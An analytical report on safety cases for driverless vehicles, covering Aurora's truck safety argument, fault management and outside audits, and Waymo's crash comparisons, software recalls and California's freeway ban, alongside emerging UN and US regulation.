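Aurora sets out its safety argument in a mixture of prose and goal structuring notation, according to its slides *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (2021). A diagram in this notation places each claim above the narrower claims that support it, with evidence at the bottom. Notes give context and explain how the engineers divided the claims. The diagram resembles a fault tree, but it gives reasons to believe that the vehicle is safe and doesn't calculate a probability for the top claim. A fault tree can serve as evidence for one of the lower claims.

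Aurora selects whichever of the 460 claims apply to a particular truck and use. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) gives the example of claim G1.4.1.4.2, which restricts access to vehicles and their keys to qualified operators. This claim applies to test drives with an operator but not when nobody is on board. Other claims then apply, such as the claim that the truck can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre after a fault.

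Aurora calls a safety case closed when it has enough evidence for all the selected claims. Its measure of progress toward closing the case for the Dallas–Houston route was 93% in mid-January 2024, but driverless service didn't begin until more than a year later. Such a percentage is therefore a poor guide to how much work remains, and it doesn't measure risk.

### From a claim to its evidence

Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, trace one claim to its evidence. Claim G5.1.1.1.3, which falls under G5 on the company's trustworthiness, requires Aurora to review current industry standards continually and document its adherence to them. The evidence might include a procedure for finding new standards, a library of those found, and records of how Aurora conforms to each. Beuse and Lieu also expect evidence under G1 that links the standards to the truck's engineering requirements.

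Aurora deliberately names no standards in the claim, so it can replace an outdated one without rewriting the argument. But how much the claim means then depends on which standards Aurora selects and how strictly it interprets them.

For normal driving, Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes how engineers look for conditions the system can't handle and either change the system or avoid the conditions. The truck can't drive safely on ice, for example, so Aurora doesn't send it out on icy roads. Its trucks had never encountered a person lying on a public road, so it records people lying on test tracks. The planner combines learned behaviour with fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights.

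Aurora also recreated fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and it prevented all 29 in simulation. Even if these were a random sample of such situations, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The test also concentrates on human mistakes, so it can't show whether the system would make mistakes of its own, as Uber's did in Tempe.

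The report describes tests of perception against set requirements but doesn't give the limits or the measured miss rates. Outsiders therefore can't do the kind of calculation for Aurora that Werling and colleagues demonstrate for BMW.

### Fault management without a driver

If a truck's only steering motor fails, no software can steer it to the shoulder. Aurora's trucks therefore have redundant steering, braking, computing, communication, power management and energy storage. Aurora's head of hardware, Sandor Barna, told FreightWaves that truck manufacturers have to supply some of this equipment. Continental is also developing a separate fallback system for trucks planned from 2027, which can continue driving to a safe position if the main system fails.

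Aurora writes that its backups have "a very small risk" of failing together for the same reason, but it gives no figure. The safety of the arrangement depends on how small that risk is, as it does with Mobileye's sensor channels.

Each component continually reports on its own health. When a report is missing or outside its limits, the fault management system selects a response based on how serious the problem is. The truck may continue at a lower speed, pull onto the shoulder, or, for some faults, stop immediately. According to Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2023), the truck usually pulls over, because its redundant parts should keep it drivable until it reaches a safe place.

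Where possible, the truck avoids the shoulder of a busy freeway and drives to a preferred stopping place on a frontage road beside the highway. This reduces the risk of another vehicle hitting it but leaves more time for a second failure. Suppose the backup brakes fail once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure). The chance that they fail during a two-minute drive to the shoulder is about one in 300,000, and during a ten-minute drive to a frontage road about one in 60,000. The longer drive is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from traffic by more than it increases the danger from a second failure. A fault that also made the backup more likely to fail, such as an electrical fire, would be a reason to stop sooner.

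Remote staff receive a description of the fault and the truck's sensor data. They can advise the truck but can't drive it. Once the truck has stopped on the shoulder, they check that it is safe and try to fix the problem remotely. If they fix it, the truck can merge back into traffic by itself; otherwise, Aurora sends a roadside team.

After a collision, the truck immobilises itself once it has stopped completely. That rule would have prevented Cruise's car from moving off again with a pedestrian underneath. It doesn't cover the time between the impact and the stop, when the truck could still drag someone.

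### A lost lidar at highway speed

In June 2022, Aurora began testing these responses on Texas highways with two operators in the cab. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022) describes a test in which one of them cut off the data from the front centre lidar:

1. The monitoring software detected that data was missing and identified the sensor.
2. The fault management system judged that losing this lidar could be a critical safety risk.
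3. The truck switched on its hazard lights, slowed down and looked for a wide enough shoulder.
4. It pulled over and stopped, and an operator then drove it back onto the highway.

A rough calculation shows why the truck slowed first. At 65 mph it travels 29 metres a second. With a one-second delay and braking at 4 m/s² (invented but plausible values for a loaded truck), it needs

29 + 29² / (2 × 4) ≈ 134 m

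to stop. If the remaining sensors could reliably detect an obstacle only 100 metres ahead, the highest speed from which it could stop in time would be about 55 mph. Slowing to that speed at a gentle 1 m/s² takes about 4.5 seconds, during which the truck covers 120 metres while driving too fast for its remaining sensors. Its other sensors must therefore have enough range to cover this period, or it must brake harder and accept a greater risk of being hit from behind.

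Aurora reported completing dozens of such tests a day and treats them as evidence for its safety case, but the article gives no success rate. Cutting off the data is the easiest sensor fault to detect, and a lidar that keeps sending plausible but slightly wrong distances would be harder to catch. The truck monitors its sensors' range and signal quality and can clean a dirty lens in a fraction of a second. That covers some performance insufficiencies, but the normal-driving branch of the argument must still address objects that perception misses with clean, working sensors.

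Real faults provide some additional evidence. Aurora's *Prioritizing Safety* describes a truck that had a tyre blowout, detected the problem and stopped on the shoulder.

### Driverless operation since 2025

Aurora began driverless commercial service between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, with an observer in the back of the cab. Weeks later, the truck manufacturer Paccar asked that the observer sit behind the wheel because the truck still contained prototype parts, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix*. Aurora said there was no safety or technical problem and that the observer did not interact with the truck while it was driving itself.

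If that is right, the observer was not part of the safety argument, and Aurora could fairly keep calling the trucks driverless. But Paccar, which knew its own parts, wanted a person in the seat, and its request shows that closing a safety case doesn't oblige anyone else to accept it.

The service then expanded to night driving and to routes as far as Phoenix. In early 2026, Jacobs reported in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that Aurora had 30 trucks, ten of them fully driverless, and had told shareholders its safety record was perfect over more than 250,000 driverless miles. Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that Aurora's driverless total was nearly 440,000 miles by the end of June and that its network had ten routes in July.

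Even if the record had remained perfect for all 440,000 miles, it would show with 95% confidence only that crashes are rarer than about one per 147,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating a match with the human injury rate (a rate for all vehicles, not just trucks) would take 3.9 million miles, about nine times as far. Aurora's miles also span several software releases, and none were driven with the hardware it introduced next.

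That second-generation system went into service in July 2026 on International LT trucks with nobody in the front seats, after Aurora closed a safety case for the new truck. A member of the roadside team may ride in the back on some trips but does not supervise the driving. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*, citing a Morgan Stanley research note, reported that Paccar and Volvo had still not fully approved operation without an observer in their own trucks.

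In August, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the state's rules repealed (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Aurora had planned to have about 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. In October it was forecasting a 150% increase in revenue in 2027 from its late-2026 level, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

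### What the rules require

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for evaluating autonomous products, centers on the safety case. Beuse and Lieu describe it as the first standard to address all of safety assurance for automated vehicles, from design to deployment. It is meant to make safety case assessments repeatable, so that different assessors check for the same gaps. It requires developers to have evidence about sensing, perception and machine learning, but it sets no maximum error rates. It also doesn't cover road tests of prototypes with human supervisors, so Aurora had to write its own claims for those tests.

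The United Nations' new rules could make safety cases compulsory in many countries. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted Regulation 185 on automated driving systems, which covers cars, buses and trucks, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will become law at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It will apply in countries that belong to the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement and have not opted out.

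A manufacturer will have to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this requires a safety management system and a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, which the approval authority reviews. The safety management system is also audited, and the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles after release. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafting group's co-chair told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-fail tests.

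Manufacturers have some choice in how they define a competent and careful driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows comparisons with a reference driver or with expected behaviour, on the presumption that no single approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the same rule with different levels of remaining risk.

The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement rather than the 1958 one, and the UN forum drafted a parallel global technical regulation for it with a similar safety-case requirement. NHTSA asked for views on that draft in January in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Once the forum establishes such a regulation, each member is expected to begin its own adoption process, but may decline and explain why. US federal rules don't require a safety case, and the safety self-assessment that the NTSB wanted to make compulsory after the Tempe crash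 is still voluntary. Aurora's 2025 report is its fourth such self-assessment.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who judges the safety case | Data on subsystem errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | An assessor | Evidence about the parts, but no maximum error rates |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | The approval authority | Mainly a vehicle-level argument |
| Global technical regulation | Needs adoption by each country | Depends on the country | Mainly a vehicle-level argument |
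| US federal rules | No safety case required | Nobody | None required for a safety case |

The global regulation comes closest to addressing a system's individual parts in its provisions on failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June proposal under which manufacturers would describe how the system responds to failures, including any fallback, redundancy or diversity of systems. Such a description could show that a truck has two braking circuits, but not how often both fail together. An authority that wants to test a claim that parts fail independently would have to ask for that evidence itself.

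A vehicle-level argument can cover failures that arise from the way parts work together, as the prediction error in Tempe and the wrong fallback in San Francisco both did. Checking each part's error rate against a limit might not have revealed those problems. But a regulator who sees only the vehicle-level argument can't tell whether its numbers depend on failures being independent.

### Who marks the safety case

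Aurora writes its own safety case, and its Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, decides when the case is finished. If the truck fails a requirement in testing, the board can have the problem fixed, or reduce or accept the risk. A finished case can therefore include failed requirements whose risk the board accepted, and the company has a commercial interest in launching.

Aurora's main reply was to commission an outside audit of its safety management system in 2024 from the German testing company TÜV SÜD. The auditors spent two months examining documents and interviewing staff, and concluded that Aurora exceeded industry guidance. The audit provides evidence about how the company manages safety but doesn't show how well the truck detects pedestrians.

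In a more extensive 2026 review, Edge Case, the company that proposed linking hazard logs to fault trees, spent three months examining the structure of the whole safety case and checking a sample of the claims against their evidence. It measured them against UL 4600, ISO 26262 and other guidance, and confirmed that the case was well structured and actively maintained. Edge Case chose the sample itself, but Aurora hired the company, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says Urmson does not select projects or influence reports. That safeguard helps, but an assessor without such a tie would be more convincing.

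A reviewer who samples claims can also miss the weak ones. If five of 460 claims had inadequate evidence and a reviewer checked 50 at random (invented figures), there would be a 56% chance of missing all five. A skilled reviewer would do better by concentrating on the riskiest claims, but reviewers have no settled method for evaluating safety cases. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) argues that developers have put much more effort into building safety cases than anyone has put into ways of evaluating them, and proposes a three-stage procedure.

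The UN regulation gives the review to a public authority, which addresses the conflict of interest better if the authority has enough expertise. Beuse and Lieu oppose making safety cases compulsory because they fear that companies would treat them as a formality. That risk is real, but a voluntary system lets a company choose its assessor and decide how much to publish. Beuse and Lieu also argue that every developer should share its safety case openly. Outsiders can look for missing topics in Aurora's published claims, but most of the evidence needed to verify the claims is private.

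Safety performance indicators provide a check on the safety case that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument. Aurora tracks measures such as hard braking and investigates if the rate rises. If a truck braked hard once every 1,000 miles (an invented figure), 440,000 miles would include about 440 such events, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10% and notice a substantial rise. Aurora does not publish these rates in its safety report, so for now only the company and those it shares them with can use them to challenge its safety case.

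## Waymo's safety case and its recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the kind of outcome data that Aurora keeps private. Its robotaxis have driven enough miles without a human driver to be compared statistically with human drivers, and the robotaxis' injury rate is much lower. But between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five software recalls, and California barred its driverless cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

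### How Waymo decides that a release is safe

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) divides the company's safety work into three layers. The hardware layer includes redundant brakes and steering, and a planned response to each kind of failure. The behavioural layer is the driving software, which Waymo judges on how well it avoids crashes, completes trips and follows traffic rules. The operations layer includes remote staff, who can advise a car but not steer it, and a field safety programme that collects reports of problems after each release.

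Work on the behavioural layer starts with hazard analysis. Engineers then test the software in scenarios and estimate its overall performance by replaying recorded drives. They also simulate what the car would have done if a test driver had not taken over. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits this layer because engineers can start from a command such as "move off while the school bus's stop arm is out" and look for reasons why the software could issue it with every component working. In 2025, Waymo's cars moved off while school buses had their stop arms out, even though every component was working.

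Waymo introduced its approach to building a safety case in *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023), and *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises that approach. Waymo sets acceptance criteria for the hazards in each layer and separately assesses how credible the argument is. It treats safety before launch as a prediction that experience on the road has to confirm, so a recall is evidence against that prediction.

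Waymo's announcement *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before any safety-relevant software update, new city or new type of vehicle. The criteria cover whether the system meets its requirements, performs well in the intended place and keeps known risks low, and whether monitoring would catch new risks. A steering committee and a Safety Board check that the remaining risk stays within targets chosen in advance. The announcement gives no figures for those targets.

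### One large model and a separate check

Waymo has largely replaced the chain of separate modules with one large learned model. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the model fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and another part, a vision-language model, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Unlike a pure end-to-end network, the model also outputs descriptions of objects and road features that other software can check.

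A separate onboard validation layer verifies the trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer itself uses AI and checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

This is the doer-checker pattern, and its value depends on what information the checker uses. The decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies on those signals, a scene that causes an error in the model can cause one in the check too. Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't report how many dangerous trajectories it catches.

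Driving past a stopped school bus breaks the law, so a validation layer that checks against traffic laws should reject it. Waymo's recall filing on school buses doesn't mention the layer. It may have lacked the rule, allowed an exception to it, or worked from the same wrong interpretation of the scene.

### The comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The data come from Waymo, and the counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published rates and reductions.

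| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury in a rear-end crash | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo takes its own crash counts from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and includes crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

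Random variation matters most for serious-injury crashes, because Waymo had only about three. A rough calculation that treats the human rate as exact gives a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 99% for the reduction in these crashes, and 79% to 85% for the reduction in all injury crashes.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Its lower accident rate might then mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. But in a study Waymo did with the insurer Swiss Re, its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, although that benchmark still includes distracted drivers.

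The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, also compared Waymo with human drivers and found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds that a person would normally report to the police, but this figure depends more on judgement, because the researchers had to decide which of 736 minor incidents people would report. They kept only 22%. The 68% figure also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

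Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough. Its total is nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show a death rate as low as that of human drivers, but their figure assumes no deaths. The total leaves out freeway driving, so it provides no evidence about safety there. It also combines many software releases, which makes it weak evidence about a release that was on the road for two months.

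### Five recalls and what happened after the fixes

Waymo owns its cars and updates them wirelessly, so it often files a recall after installing the fix. One such recall, in May 2025, followed at least seven low-speed crashes into chains, gates and similar barriers. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that the software had sometimes failed to detect these thin objects. Missed detections played a smaller part in the later recalls, in which the car had often detected the hazard but responded wrongly.

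| Recall and filing date | What failed | Limit on where the cars drove | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 10 December 2025 | Staying stopped for a bus | None | Violations continued |
| Flooded roads, 6 May 2026 | Stopping for water the car had detected | Kept away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely | Only an interim fix at filing; cars still entered flooded streets in May |
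| Freeway construction zones, 17 June 2026 | Recognising the zone and giving it priority over other hazards | Freeway driving paused in May | At least 11 incidents in October and November |
| Closed freeway lanes, 19 November 2026 | Staying out of a closed lane | No freeways | No software fix yet |
| Manual traffic control, 19 November 2026 | Obeying an officer after losing sight of them | None reported | Completed on 6 November; too early to judge |

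The school-bus failure began in August 2025, when a software update changed how Waymo's cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes treated itself as blocking the bus and drove on, as Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Separate tests of the prediction software and the priority-vehicle feature could easily have missed this, because the danger came from combining them.

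Waymo's own monitoring detected the first case on 22 September, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then its cars had received 12 citations but caused no collisions. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin counted 19 violations, including one with a student still in the road, and that at least five came after Waymo had reported a fix. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked and found that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Cars still waiting for the update can't explain that finding.

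The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026. An empty robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In a fault tree with a leaf for "fails to detect water", this event would count as a success because the car detected the water. Waymo changed its maps and weather controls the same day, but in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The new limits covered only faster roads, so the flooded streets may have been slower ones that the limits did not cover.

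In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put avoiding other freeway hazards first, or both. A June update improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made the car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

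Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. The company reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. In a fault tree for "drives in a closed lane", an OR gate would join the missed sign, the unrecognised cones and the wrong priority. Each fix can make one branch less likely and leave the others unchanged. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision, but a sample this small is compatible with a collision in up to about 24% of such incidents.

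### The crash at a junction under police control

On 8 May 2026, one of the officers directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

A crash report from Austin that month, available as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same event. According to the report, one of the officers had directed the other car into the junction. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph and slowed to yield, but the cars still touched. Nobody reported an injury, and tow trucks removed both vehicles.

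The top event of a fault tree is "enters the junction against an officer's stop signal and collides". An AND gate joins four inputs:

- An officer has stopped the car and has not released it.
- The software no longer applies the stop signal (OR gate).
  - It loses the signal with the officer (AND gate): traffic blocks the view, and the signal counts only while the officer is visible.
  - It mistakes another gesture for permission to go.
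- The junction looks clear.
- The car detects a crossing vehicle too late (OR gate): an obstruction hides the vehicle, or perception misses it.

The tree has four minimal cut sets, two of which have five events. The crash matches one of those two, which consists of the stop signal, the blocked view, the rule that a signal counts only while the officer is visible, the apparently clear junction and the hidden vehicle. The rule is an inference from the car's behaviour, since the published accounts don't describe the code. Of the five events, Waymo's engineers fully control only the rule.

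The other events tend to happen together. An officer usually stops one road to let traffic on another go, and that traffic can hide both the officer and the next vehicle.

The missing requirement could concern tracking or memory. A tracking requirement would keep the officer on the object list while a truck passes in front. That alone would not have been enough, because the software could keep the officer on the list and still drop the instruction to stop. A memory requirement would keep the instruction in force even if the software lost track of the officer. It might read: "After an authorised person stops the car, it remains stopped until an authorised person releases it or remote staff confirm that manual control has ended."

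That memory requirement is the most clearly missing. The car had recognized the signal and followed it, so better gesture recognition would not have prevented the crash. The failure resembles the one in Tempe, where the system discarded a track.

A car that remembers an instruction to stop could miss the release gesture and block the junction, perhaps in front of an ambulance. A time limit would be a poor solution, because if the instruction expired after 10 seconds, a line of trucks that took 15 seconds to pass would recreate the crash. Asking remote staff is safer but slower. As a second protection, the car could creep forward whenever something hides the cross traffic, as the RSS rules for hidden areas require. At 8 mph, the car in the crash was either moving too fast for what it could see or had no room left to yield.

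Waymo began installing its fix in mid-September, four months after the crash. But a rule about hand signals would not cover every way police control traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes the "traffic break", in which California patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Drivers understand that they should stay behind, even without a hand signal or sign. On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break.

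### California's freeway ban

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November 2026 and made the order public six days later. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It cited the traffic break and an incident in which three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, published by The Straits Times.

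In 2023, the California DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of an operation without suspending the rest. Waymo can therefore keep carrying passengers on California's other streets and test on freeways with a person at the wheel. The ban on driverless freeway driving has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

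Waymo responded by suspending freeway service in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that this was Waymo's second freeway pause since it launched the service in 2025.

Both measures narrow the operational design domain. BMW chose a narrow domain before launch to make its safety argument manageable, but Waymo and the DMV narrowed Waymo's domain after failures on the road. Keeping cars off freeways works immediately and doesn't depend on the software that failed, because a car can avoid freeways using its map alone. The flood limits are less reliable because Waymo has to predict where water will collect.

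A narrower operating domain can also create problems at its edge. In April 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use Bay Area freeways, one reached a closed road beside a Highway 101 ramp. Its only other route was the freeway, so it pulled over in an area blocked off with cones. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that other cars followed it in and six robotaxis got stuck. Keeping cars off freeways also does not solve problems with school buses, hand signals or roadworks on ordinary streets.

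The ban also limits the evidence Waymo can gather to get it lifted. Waymo must now rely on simulation, test tracks and supervised driving, but it argues in its ten lessons that full autonomy reveals situations these methods miss. If supervised cars handled 300 lane closures without a failure, the rule of three would show only that they fail at fewer than 1% of closures. A fleet that met 1,000 closures a month (an invented figure) could still drive into as many as ten.

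### Average safety and specific hazards

Waymo's defenders can argue that the record shows a safe system with some visible faults. People drive past school buses too, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often they do so before it decided on that recall. Nobody reported an injury in the bus violations, the autumn lane closures or the Austin crash. Waymo also monitors its fleet closely and must report collisions that many human drivers wouldn't, so its mistakes are easier to find. If human drivers replaced its cars on ordinary streets, there would probably be more injuries.

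But an average can hide a serious hazard. If Waymo's cars had also seriously injured five children in separate crashes at school buses, the company would have had about eight serious crashes instead of three, still 86% fewer than human drivers would be expected to have. Few people would accept that as a reason to leave the fault in place. Infobae reports a related criticism from Koopman, who argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. Waymo says its crash comparison isn't meant to establish whether the system is safe enough, and leaves that to the safety case.

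The recalls point to a weakness in the hazard analysis, though Waymo had not entirely overlooked these hazards. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that when Waymo launched freeway rides in November 2025, its engineering director Pierre Kreitmann said construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Waymo had difficulty turning a known hazard into requirements that held in every situation.

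School buses, cones, officers and traffic breaks all impose temporary instructions that override normal driving. Analysts using STPA could ask, for each one, what might make the software resume normal driving too soon. The cause was a courtesy feature in the bus case, partly the priority given to other hazards in the cone case, and a blocked view in the officer case. Waymo fixed these causes one at a time, which would explain why similar failures kept occurring.

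The average is good evidence for letting Waymo continue on city streets, but it doesn't cover freeways, so it can't justify a return to them. The failures after a fix are more worrying than the original ones, because Waymo's release criteria apply to safety-relevant updates and should have shown that the fixes were inadequate. Twelve school bus citations would be alarming in a thousand encounters but might be better than human drivers manage in a million. Waymo could make its record easier to judge by publishing, for each release, how often its cars meet a stopped school bus or a closed lane and how often they respond wrongly.
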